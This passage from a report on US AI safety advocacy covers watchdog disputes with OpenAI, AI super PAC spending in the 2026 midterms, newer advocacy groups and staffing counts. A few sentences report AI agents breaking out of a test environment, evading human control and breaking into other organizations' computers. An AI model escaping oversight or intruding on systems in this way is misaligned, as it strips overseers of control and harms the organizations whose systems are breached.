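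Sources may also become more cautious. Johnston had promised confidentiality to people who helped with *The OpenAI Files*, and OpenAI's subpoena asked for their names. He did not produce a list of them, but current employees who read about the case would have learned of the request.

The publicity helped Encode, which according to Qureshi got more attention from the dispute than it had ever had. The dispute also made it harder for OpenAI to present itself as a friend of regulation. But Bell complained that reporters were now writing about subpoenas instead of the restructuring, which she considered far more important. Calvin posted his thread 17 days before OpenAI signed its agreement with California, when the campaigners most needed public attention on the agreement's terms.

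### Watchdog work in 2026

A year after OpenAI signed the agreement, the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded how well the company had kept to the terms. On control of the non-profit, it concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The Foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline for adding an independent director. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

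The Tech Oversight Project focused mainly on the political power of large technology companies. In April 2026, when new campaign finance reports came out, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) publicized how much a few technology executives were spending to elect candidates who would override state AI laws. A coalition of parents, child-safety groups, environmentalists and AI safety groups asked members of Congress to disavow the executives' support. The tactic resembles Johnston's, but is meant to embarrass politicians rather than companies.

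The Midas Project turned to SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own safety plans. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that Johnston accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law with three releases. The accusation rests on the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each risk a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

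Johnston found no such levels in what OpenAI published about the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document only explained how its existing practices matched legal requirements.

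That defense is weakest on loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for that risk, so the older policy can't simply stand in for the newer one. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test environment that July, which made loss of control the risk outsiders most wanted it to assess. But OpenAI may have done the assessment without publishing it, and a watchdog that works from public documents can't tell whether it did. California's attorney general can demand the missing records and seek a fine. Even the maximum fine for all three releases would be trivial for OpenAI, so bad publicity may still worry the company more.

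## 2025 and 2026: election money and a second wave of groups

While watchdogs were fighting OpenAI over its legal structure, the company's president was helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that he and other technology investors launched in August 2025. It would support politicians who wanted light AI regulation and attack some who did not. AI safety advocates responded with their own election committees. By the November 2026 midterms, each side had spent more than $50 million.

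### Leading the Future

The new network, Leading the Future, started with $100 million. Its backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). They wanted Congress to set one national framework for AI in place of state laws. Meta separately set up super PACs to fight regulation in the states.

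Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two shared a strategist. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. A few expensive attacks like these can make other politicians cautious, so the super PAC does not have to attack them all. It also supports friendly candidates in both parties, who may remember the help when they vote.

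But AI was harder to defend than crypto. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* pointed out that few Americans own cryptocurrency, while public anger at the AI industry was growing faster than many people in either party had expected.

By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. In the first three months of that year, the main super PAC raised $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An offshoot, Build American AI, bought advertisements about legislation instead of candidates.

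The first candidate ads ran in December 2025. One supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas. It never mentioned AI directly, only "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The other attacked Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

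### Public First

Former House members Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First late in 2025 to support candidates who wanted AI safeguards. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies on AI policy, and Stewart had lobbied for the AI Policy Network.

The main organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4). Of its three election committees, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Public First PAC supports both. The organization had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson said the money was meant to show that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

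Anthropic was the largest known donor. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organizations. A person familiar with the matter told Axios at the end of June that the company had given nothing more, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic. A second gift would explain most of the difference. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, links to a July 22 Reuters story about Anthropic donating $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

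Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's donation on elections. The restriction has less effect than it appears to, because a gift that pays for salaries and issue ads lets an organization spend other donors' money on candidates. Issue ads are also hard to distinguish from election ads. In early 2026, Public First planned television ads thanking Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on technology, according to Built In. Blackburn, who had led the Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, was running for governor of Tennessee at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs, which may spend it on elections.

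Industry money therefore funded both networks. A voter could reasonably see their contest as a fight between OpenAI's president and Anthropic, but the two sides also disagreed about policy, especially whether Congress should override state laws.

### The Bores primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Another committee supporting him had received $3.5 million from a crypto billionaire.

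The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had kept the author of a law it disliked out of Congress but had not elected an opponent of regulation. Its real aim was probably to warn other politicians, and some Democrats heeded the warning. In September, party advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid discussing AI regulation for fear of attack ads, according to a Politico report summarized in Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*.

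The attack also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million in 2026, backed out of giving another $25 million. In mid-October, Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

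Bores did not win his party's nomination, even though Public First put almost a quarter of its stated midterm spending into his race and outspent his attackers by nearly two to one. He might have done worse without the money, but there is no way to know.

### The midterm results

The spending and results in this table come from an NDTV Profit report published two days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

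| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Republican arm | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |
| Democratic arm | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Average spending per candidate | About $3.7 million | About $1.1 million |

The averages are rough, because some of the money went to other purposes. Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, while the two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million. Her count covers only federal races, so it leaves out spending such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into ads for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida. Issue advertising and payments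 to other committees may account for much of the remaining difference.

The best-known winners backed by Public First had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat after Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won the state's 8th District after making that work central to his campaign. They will be able to explain to colleagues how such laws work in practice, which few members of Congress can do.

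Public First also helped Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, win a close primary against a progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. The Republicans the network backed did worse, and several lost. One exception was Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

Leading the Future had its worst defeat in South Carolina, where American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

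### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's won 59 percent. These rates are weak evidence of which network used its money better, because most congressional seats are safe for one party.

If a super PAC backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight in evenly matched races, it should expect 44 of the 48 to win, a success rate of 92 percent, even if its money has no effect. It can raise the rate further by making small contributions to more safe candidates.

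A Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing efforts. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had established Fairshake's reputation, won back a Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

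Leading the Future followed a similar strategy. In the spring it pledged $2 million to support Trump-endorsed candidates in the Republican Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described two of the three as front-runners. The network later spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Sledge's count, a few days before the vote, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's primary.

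Spending on primaries can make sense because the primary is often the only real contest in a safe district. For the same reason, a win in November is not evidence of whether the money helped. Foushee's narrow primary victory is more useful evidence, but it does not show whether she would have won without Public First.

The count also includes only candidates whom a network supported, so Leading the Future's 41 successes do not include its largest single effort, the defeat of Bores. The count is further distorted because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Most of the Republicans in close races who had support from either network lost, and Public First would probably have had a better record with the same candidates in a better year for Republicans.

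The winners may not vote as their supporters hoped, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future ran ads for him. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the network helped most, said AI could "destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

### After the vote

The results probably helped advocates most by weakening the threat that had kept candidates quiet. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said members of Congress would now fear voters more than industry money. Some Democrats immediately promised action. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quoted Representative Greg Casar as saying that the new House majority had to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey as promising a flood of subpoenas to technology executives.

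On November 25, leading Democrats called for new restrictions after Axios reported on internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). They can hold hearings in the House without Republican votes. Passing a law is much harder because Trump can veto it and, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, it needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that wants to stop regulation can succeed with a minority of senators, while Public First has to help build a majority across both parties. The losses among the Republicans it backed therefore matter more than its overall record suggests.

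Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Bores has started an advocacy group to influence how Democrats respond to AI.

### Groups for conservatives, tech workers and families

The first wave of advocacy groups differed mainly in method, such as lobbying, polling or protest. Most groups formed from 2025 onwards chose a particular audience. One reason is that other AI risks worry the public more than extinction does. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

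Brendan Steinhauser founded the Alliance for Secure AI, which was active by mid-2025. He had been an early organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and run campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and other Texas Republicans, according to the *Alliance for Secure AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. His group specializes in public communication and works with both parties. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job losses in which AI was cited as a factor. The group still puts AI safety first, and uses the jobs issue to reach people who have never worried about losing control of AI.

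#### Humans First

Humans First had a more complicated start. Joe Allen, a technology writer and editor for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, began talking in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety about a popular movement that would include both Trump supporters and disaffected liberals. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in California in January 2026. The Center gave it a loan to begin with, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has also supported the Center.)

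The group launched in March with a left wing and a right wing but abandoned that structure within weeks. Amy Kremer, who led the right wing, became chair of a purely conservative organization in April, and the left wing began forming its own group. Kremer had been a prominent Tea Party activist and had helped organize the Washington rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. She said conservatives and liberals talked to their supporters too differently to share an organization. Allen, who had wanted to avoid political parties, left the group.

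Steinhauser had recommended Kremer for her talent for rallying large numbers of ordinary people. Her long record of supporting Trump also made her loyalty hard to question, but critics on the right attacked the group's origins. One of them, Jordan Schachtel, argued that people linked to effective altruism were repackaging their usual policies for conservatives. Kremer told the Washington Examiner in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, who had not donated to the Center "for several years."

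That understates the connection. Moskovitz's foundation was the Center's largest known donor in 2023 and 2024, and the Center paid for the launch of Humans First. By the summer of 2026 the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. Still, the Center's money does not show that the group's supporters are insincere. On the group's national day of protest, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people protesting against a data center in New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who belonged to neither party, and they knew little about Humans First except its name.

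Humans First began as an AI safety project. Its first major request came in May 2026, when it led an open letter urging Trump to require safety tests of frontier models before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed, including Bannon. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also listed Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories. Since then the group has focused more on opposing data centers, which attracts larger crowds but does little by itself to make AI models safe.

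#### Guardrails Alliance and Guardrails Action

Progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. It had about $5 million from technology workers, labor unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). It put $250,000 into the Bores primary. Bores's own advertising featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, his family says, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

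The founders of Guardrails Alliance describe their aim mainly in terms of power. Thomas told The New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology industry. The group wants rules for AI companies, but it does not put catastrophic risk first.

In October the super PAC announced $1.2 million of ads against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The same day, Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

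Flint and Gomez both lost. A strong year for Democrats may be enough to explain Flint's defeat, but not Gomez's, since Gomez lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance had also spent $300,000 to support her, but voters in the district may have preferred her for reasons unrelated to AI.

#### Alliance for a Better Future

Alliance for a Better Future represents social conservatives and grew out of the fight over the 2025 moratorium. Brad Littlejohn, who chairs its policy council, writes in *Fighting for a Better Future* that a small group of conservatives working on AI policy organized against the moratorium in a private group chat and stayed in touch after winning. He worked with AI entrepreneur Tim Estes to turn the chat into an organization, which launched on March 23, 2026, with Janet Kelly as chief executive.

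Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying, advertising and public education in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). That would be several times what ARI spent in 2024. Coverage of the launch did not name the group's donors.

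The group's priorities are children, workers and American control of AI. It treats catastrophic risk mostly as a national security issue. Its founders' slogan, "no preemption without protection," suggests a possible conflict with the safety groups, because Congress might satisfy the group by overriding state AI laws in exchange for strong protections for children and workers, even if the bill did little about frontier models.

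### From opposing bills to making joint demands

All of these groups could oppose a federal law that weakened state rules without agreeing on a replacement. In June 2026 the progressive group Demand Progress got more than 130 organizations, including the service employees' union and the Center for Biological Diversity, to back a letter against the Obernolte–Trahan draft. They objected that the draft would freeze state regulation for three years, the Orlando Advocate reported in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

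That summer, AI agents evaded human control and broke into other organizations' computers, and some of the groups responded by asking together for government action. ARI helped lead a joint call for Trump to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Then, on September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

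The signatories argued that the companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted outside evaluators to examine AI development as well as finished products, which would cover systems used only inside a company. They wrote that whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots also deserved attention, but that any federal framework should include at least their three demands.

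About eight of the 20 organizations work mainly on AI safety or began there, including ARI, Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI. Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded in January 2026, signed too. It is trying to organize people across party lines, as Humans First had first intended to do. The other organizations came largely from consumer protection, campaigns for democratic reform, and criticism of the technology industry. The individuals were:

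- Alex Bores
- Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Girish Sastry of Guidelight
- Alexander Turner, an AI researcher

According to ARI's published copy, ControlAI and PauseAI US, which want to stop the development of superintelligence, did not sign the letter about regulating it. Neither did Humans First or Alliance for a Better Future, though one of the Alliance's members, the Institute for Family Studies, did. Groups may have had practical reasons for not signing, such as a short deadline, so a missing name does not prove disagreement.

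Common Cause and Public Citizen signed both the June and September letters. Demand Progress organized the June letter and signed the September one through its lobbying arm. In three months, these groups, which had little history in AI safety, had moved from opposing a bill to requesting audits of frontier models. They had not offered to give up any state laws in return.

### The money expected from AI company employees

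The field may soon have much more money to spend if AI company employees become rich when their employers go public, as Anton Leicht, a critic of ARI, expects. Many of these employees care deeply about AI safety and think the government is handling it badly, so some may put their money into politics. Leicht argues that the field is too narrow to use that money well.

Few organizations are ready to receive large political gifts. A donor needs a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC with experienced staff and contacts in Congress, and Leicht writes that only a few existed when Anthropic looked for one. The groups that receive the first large gifts then build a track record and better connections, which makes them the obvious choice for the next donor.

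Leicht thinks these groups also share ARI's strategy of waiting for a better offer on preemption. A donor who would rather trade some state laws for strict federal rules on frontier models may find no organization or candidate with that position, and can then only support the nearest alternative or give nothing. Leicht fears that if all the money goes to a few visible groups, it will provoke opponents and scare candidates away from the subject, as industry spending had already done. He wants donors to start new groups early, including some that can reach Republicans and the 2028 presidential candidates.

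The Bores primary supports Leicht's warning about concentration, since one candidate lost despite $15 million in support. His essay also described the alliance against preemption as good at blocking bills but bad at agreeing on anything else. The September letter, which came later, weakens that claim because some of the alliance's members agreed on a federal safety standard. But they refused the bargain he most wants someone to explore, and so far the newer groups have widened the range of audiences more than the range of policies.

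Starting more groups has risks. Humans First tried to reach people older organizations could not reach, but critics soon traced its money to the same small circle of funders. If a few hundred AI employees paid for a dozen new groups, opponents could call all of them fronts. Naming the donors publicly would help, though many of them would own shares in the companies they wanted to regulate. Small groups are also fragile, as the Center for AI Policy found when it could not raise $1.6 million.

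Carson has promised that no politician who supports safeguards will stand alone. This partly answers Leicht, because a large, dependable network can protect a lawmaker better than several small ones. But ARI, which Carson also leads, made the promise harder to believe by running ads against Lori Trahan, whose draft included new safety rules. A lawmaker might reasonably ask whether the promise covers someone who supports safeguards but accepts preemption.

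AI company employees are already using their money and influence, before their shares become valuable. Some technology workers gave to Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that is not cautious in its tactics. Others at OpenAI used their influence without donating, and Brockman withheld $25 million, five times what Guardrails Alliance had when it launched.

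## Who works at these groups

New donations would let these groups hire more people, but few candidates understand both advanced AI and Congress. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) therefore recruited people who knew one subject and taught them the other. Other groups employ a similar mix of political professionals and people who already worked on AI safety.

### Congress, the Pentagon and the AI safety community

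Many of the lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. Doug Calidas, who leads government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. His colleague Mitch Kominsky was technology policy counsel to Senator John Barrasso, a Republican. Kate Forscey, one of CAIP's lobbyists, had advised Representative Anna Eshoo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, on technology. Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund is also a former chief of staff.

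Former congressional staff know which aide handles an issue and what that aide needs in order to persuade a boss. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) advertised in 2024 for a government relations director with extensive experience in political strategy, lobbying or advocacy. The director would meet members of Congress, host happy hours and briefings, build relationships with technology companies and universities, and write short memos on the political benefits of CAIP's bills.

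Other people come from defense and national security. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman and under secretary of the Army. Morgan Plummer, who runs its policy design, was managing director of the National Security Innovation Network, a Defense Department program. Jared Wilhelm, an associate policy director, is a retired Navy commander and pilot who worked on policy at the Pentagon. Rachel Hovde, a policy director, was a senior adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips.

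Judging by their titles, Plummer, Wilhelm and Hovde develop policy at ARI and leave most of the lobbying to others. Their experience helps on subjects such as chip exports and military AI, and gives them credibility with lawmakers who might dismiss a philosopher's warning about superintelligence. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, has the same advantage.

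People from the effective altruism (EA) and AI safety communities usually understood the risks before they knew much about politics. Jakub Kraus, who founded CAIP's weekly newsletter and podcast, had helped write an introductory course on AI safety and done research for the Center for AI Safety. McKenna Fitzgerald, who handles ARI's external relations, was a research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Nick Beckstead made grants at Open Philanthropy before he helped found the Secure AI Project. People with these backgrounds can explain the technical arguments and often know the researchers and donors personally.

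### Organizers and lawyers

Sneha Revanur of Encode is the best-known student organizer in the field. She learned to recruit and campaign as a teenager, and Encode now uses those skills to build coalitions of established organizations. CAIP also recruited students and had a network of 25 colleges when it ran out of money. Its director, Green-Lowe, thought a single university group could seem naive to a congressional office, but 20 together could more credibly claim to speak for young Americans.

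CAIP gave this work to Ivan Torres, a community organizer with more than ten years' experience on other causes. PauseAI US's lobbyist in Washington previously worked on environmental campaigns, including for clean energy in Massachusetts and pollinator protection in California.

Lawyers write the bills and look for weaknesses in them. Jason Green-Lowe had represented people who were injured by products or unfairly fired, and had seen companies use loopholes to escape laws that looked strict on paper. He tried to close such loopholes in CAIP's model bill. He had also helped homeless shelters comply with federal rules, which taught him how much harm unnecessary paperwork can do.

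Brian McGrail, now at Encode, clerked for two federal judges and worked as a litigator, according to a biography on a Harvard University website. He then advised the deputy secretary of commerce and worked for the CAIS Action Fund. He could be classed as a lawyer, a national security official or a member of the AI safety community, and such overlaps make it hard to count how many people entered the field by each route.

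### A count of 61 people

The table sorts people by the jobs they held before joining their current group. Each person counts once, under the first of these categories that fits:

1. Congress, as a member or as staff.
2. The armed forces, the Defense Department or the Bureau of Industry and Security, including consulting work.
3. An organization that works mainly on AI safety or effective altruism.
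4. Any other background.

Internships, degrees and personal beliefs do not count.

| Group and date of its list | People | Congress | Defense and national security | AI safety or EA | Other | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, October 2026 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Center for AI Policy, from Green-Lowe, May 2025 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Encode, August 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
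| CAIS Action Fund, February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 32 | 7 |

Of the 54 people whose backgrounds are known, 32 came by none of the three main routes. They include academics, think tank researchers, press officers, consultants and a former employee of the American Dental Association. Lobbyists came by the main routes much more often than other staff did. Of the four people at ARI with "government affairs" in their titles, three had worked in Congress and the fourth had represented the air traffic controllers' union.

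More than half the names come from ARI, so the totals mostly describe one large organization. CAIP's list includes a communications director who had just left and someone from an outside firm. Encode's page doesn't list previous jobs, so the table relies on information from other sources about Revanur, McGrail and Nathan Calvin. The CAIS Action Fund's page has omitted at least one employee in the past. The count excludes ControlAI and PauseAI US.

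The rule also classifies some people oddly. Stephanie Justice of ARI counts under AI safety because she was press secretary at the Alliance for Secure AI, although her other listed jobs were in Democratic politics. Green-Lowe had been an effective altruist for 15 years but counts under "other" because he had worked as a lawyer and data scientist. Carson would count under defense instead of Congress if defense came first in the order.

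ARI's list also suggests that it hired partly through old contacts. Plummer and two of his colleagues had worked for or advised the National Security Innovation Network, and both Calidas and the chief of staff, Blair Mallin, had worked for Klobuchar. Hiring former colleagues is quick and reduces the risk of a bad choice, but it limits the range of people a group can reach.

### How many researchers, how many advocates?

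In May 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He thought the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

He worked from organizations' websites and LinkedIn, and classified people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two categories according to the work of the people around them. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers, and people who worked on recruitment or fundraising for the field.

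He did not count CAIP's ten employees, because he expected most of them to leave the field. Adding all ten as advocates would reduce the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded 64 researchers at three British organizations whose work he considered relevant to American policy. Including those researchers, but not the CAIP employees, would raise the ratio to 4.8.

Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names, so outsiders can't check whether he classified people consistently. He withheld it because some organizations prefer to look like ordinary think tanks or fear political attacks, and because he worried that a dispute over privacy would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people he trusted who had a good reason to see it.

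### The case for reversing the ratio

Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers because he thinks research on AI policy helps only if someone uses it to change what governments do. He compared the field to a building crew, which benefits from a surveyor when it has a thousand workers but needs another carpenter more when it has only two.

He ranked work by how directly it changes AI companies' incentives. He put government first because it acts directly, followed by advocates, who try to influence it. Next were people who draft bills or conduct polls for the advocates, then people who comment on proposals, and finally people who write general theory. He wanted most of the field to work in advocacy and perhaps 10 or 20 percent in drafting and similar support.

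A simple calculation supports his argument. If each researcher makes every advocate 1 percent more effective, and research has no other benefit, then 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers do as much as 169 advocates working without research. With the two numbers swapped, they do as much as 315. The gain is about 147 advocates' worth of work, whatever percentage is used.

But the calculation assumes that a researcher who changes jobs becomes as good an advocate as anyone else. Green-Lowe himself thought that the best advocates were extroverts who enjoyed meeting strangers, and that few researchers were like that. The calculation also assumes that the two-hundredth advocate would be as useful as the tenth. CAIP's two lobbyists already tried to meet once a quarter with most of the congressional staff responsible for AI, so at least in Congress, each additional advocate would probably be less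 useful.

The assumption that research has no other benefit is the most doubtful, because many researchers also advise lawmakers. Green-Lowe expected this objection, so he supposed that every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. That would add about 10 advocates and subtract 20 researchers, leaving almost three researchers for every advocate. The two kinds of work would be equal only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on advocacy and were as good at it as full-time lobbyists.

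This answers the objection about hours but is weaker evidence about influence. A committee may learn more from one conversation with a specialist in AI chips than from ten with a generalist. In California, the report by Governor Newsom's experts shaped SB 53 within months, although Encode and other advocates still had to get the bill passed.

Green-Lowe had good evidence that many offices needed basic information, which an advocate can provide without new research. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressional district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

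His method would also count policy analysts at advocacy groups as researchers, a problem he did not discuss. On ARI's 2026 staff page, 20 of the 38 people have titles in policy or research, such as policy director, analyst or fellow, so his rule would class most of the field's largest advocacy team as researchers. Many of them probably do the drafting and technical work that he wanted more of. His figures support hiring more advocates, but they are too crude to show that the ratio should be reversed.

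### A newer count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, estimates that about 500 full-time-equivalent people worldwide did non-technical AI safety work, up from 100 in 2022, and that about 600 did technical work, up from 300. Its author used an AI tool to find organizations, then checked their websites and guessed what share of each organization's staff worked on AI safety.

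The analysis sorts organizations rather than individuals. Those labeled "advocacy" have 79 of the 489 non-technical staff it lists, or 16 percent, and those labeled "research" have 161. The labels make this roughly two-to-one ratio an unreliable comparison of researchers with advocates. Encode and the AI Policy Institute appear under "governance," along with the European Union's AI Office, while the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts, appears under "advocacy." The analysis does not include ARI.

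Readers found other problems with the analysis. One worked at a Cambridge research center that was listed as having 25 people, and thought perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on the risks in question. Another thought the analysis missed many university researchers who don't belong to an AI safety organization. The analysis is good evidence that the non-technical side grew quickly, but it does not show whether the balance Green-Lowe complained about has changed.

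### Hiring people with half the skills

CAIP's experience shows why advocates are hard to find. Green-Lowe wrote that the longest-standing supporters of AI safety were mainly philosophers and computer scientists, who were among the least likely to know how to lobby, organize or practice law. Experienced Washington advocates had those skills but had usually given little thought to AI catastrophe.

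So he hired both kinds of people and had them learn from each other. Brian Waldrip had been a Republican congressman's legislative director and had worked on rules for self-driving vehicles at a House committee. Joe Kwon had a computer science degree and four years of research experience, and helped decide which AI systems the model bill should cover. Waldrip had to learn why advanced AI might be dangerous and how to explain the danger, while colleagues like Kwon had to learn how to make a case to Congress.

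CAIP's below-market pay made hiring harder. When it offered even less in 2024, the applicants "tended to have serious and obvious problems." Green-Lowe thought the training had worked well by 2025, but some people who later discussed the closure said several employees had never suited their jobs. Training on the job also takes experienced staff away from other work, which is hard for a group of ten to absorb.

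### Training programs since 2025

In 2025 Tristan Williams, a former CAIP fellow, complained that more than ten programs trained AI safety researchers but none led directly into advocacy. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* is typical of the older, research-focused programs. Its fellows spend three months in Washington meeting experts and building careers in AI policy, but their main task is a research project.

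Several newer programs come closer to what Williams wanted. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is training people with technical or other specialist knowledge to get a policy adopted, according to its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. Each fellow starts with one idea about frontier AI safety, writes a memo on it, and identifies the officials who could carry it out. FAS teaches the fellows to build coalitions and helps them meet decision-makers. The program runs from September 30, 2026, to the end of February 2027 and takes only about 100 hours in total. It pays a $5,000 stipend and ends with an event in Washington.

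The career-advice organization Successif offers a similar program, a free 17-week course for professionals who want to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy. According to *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, participants complete a final project and write an opinion article for publication.

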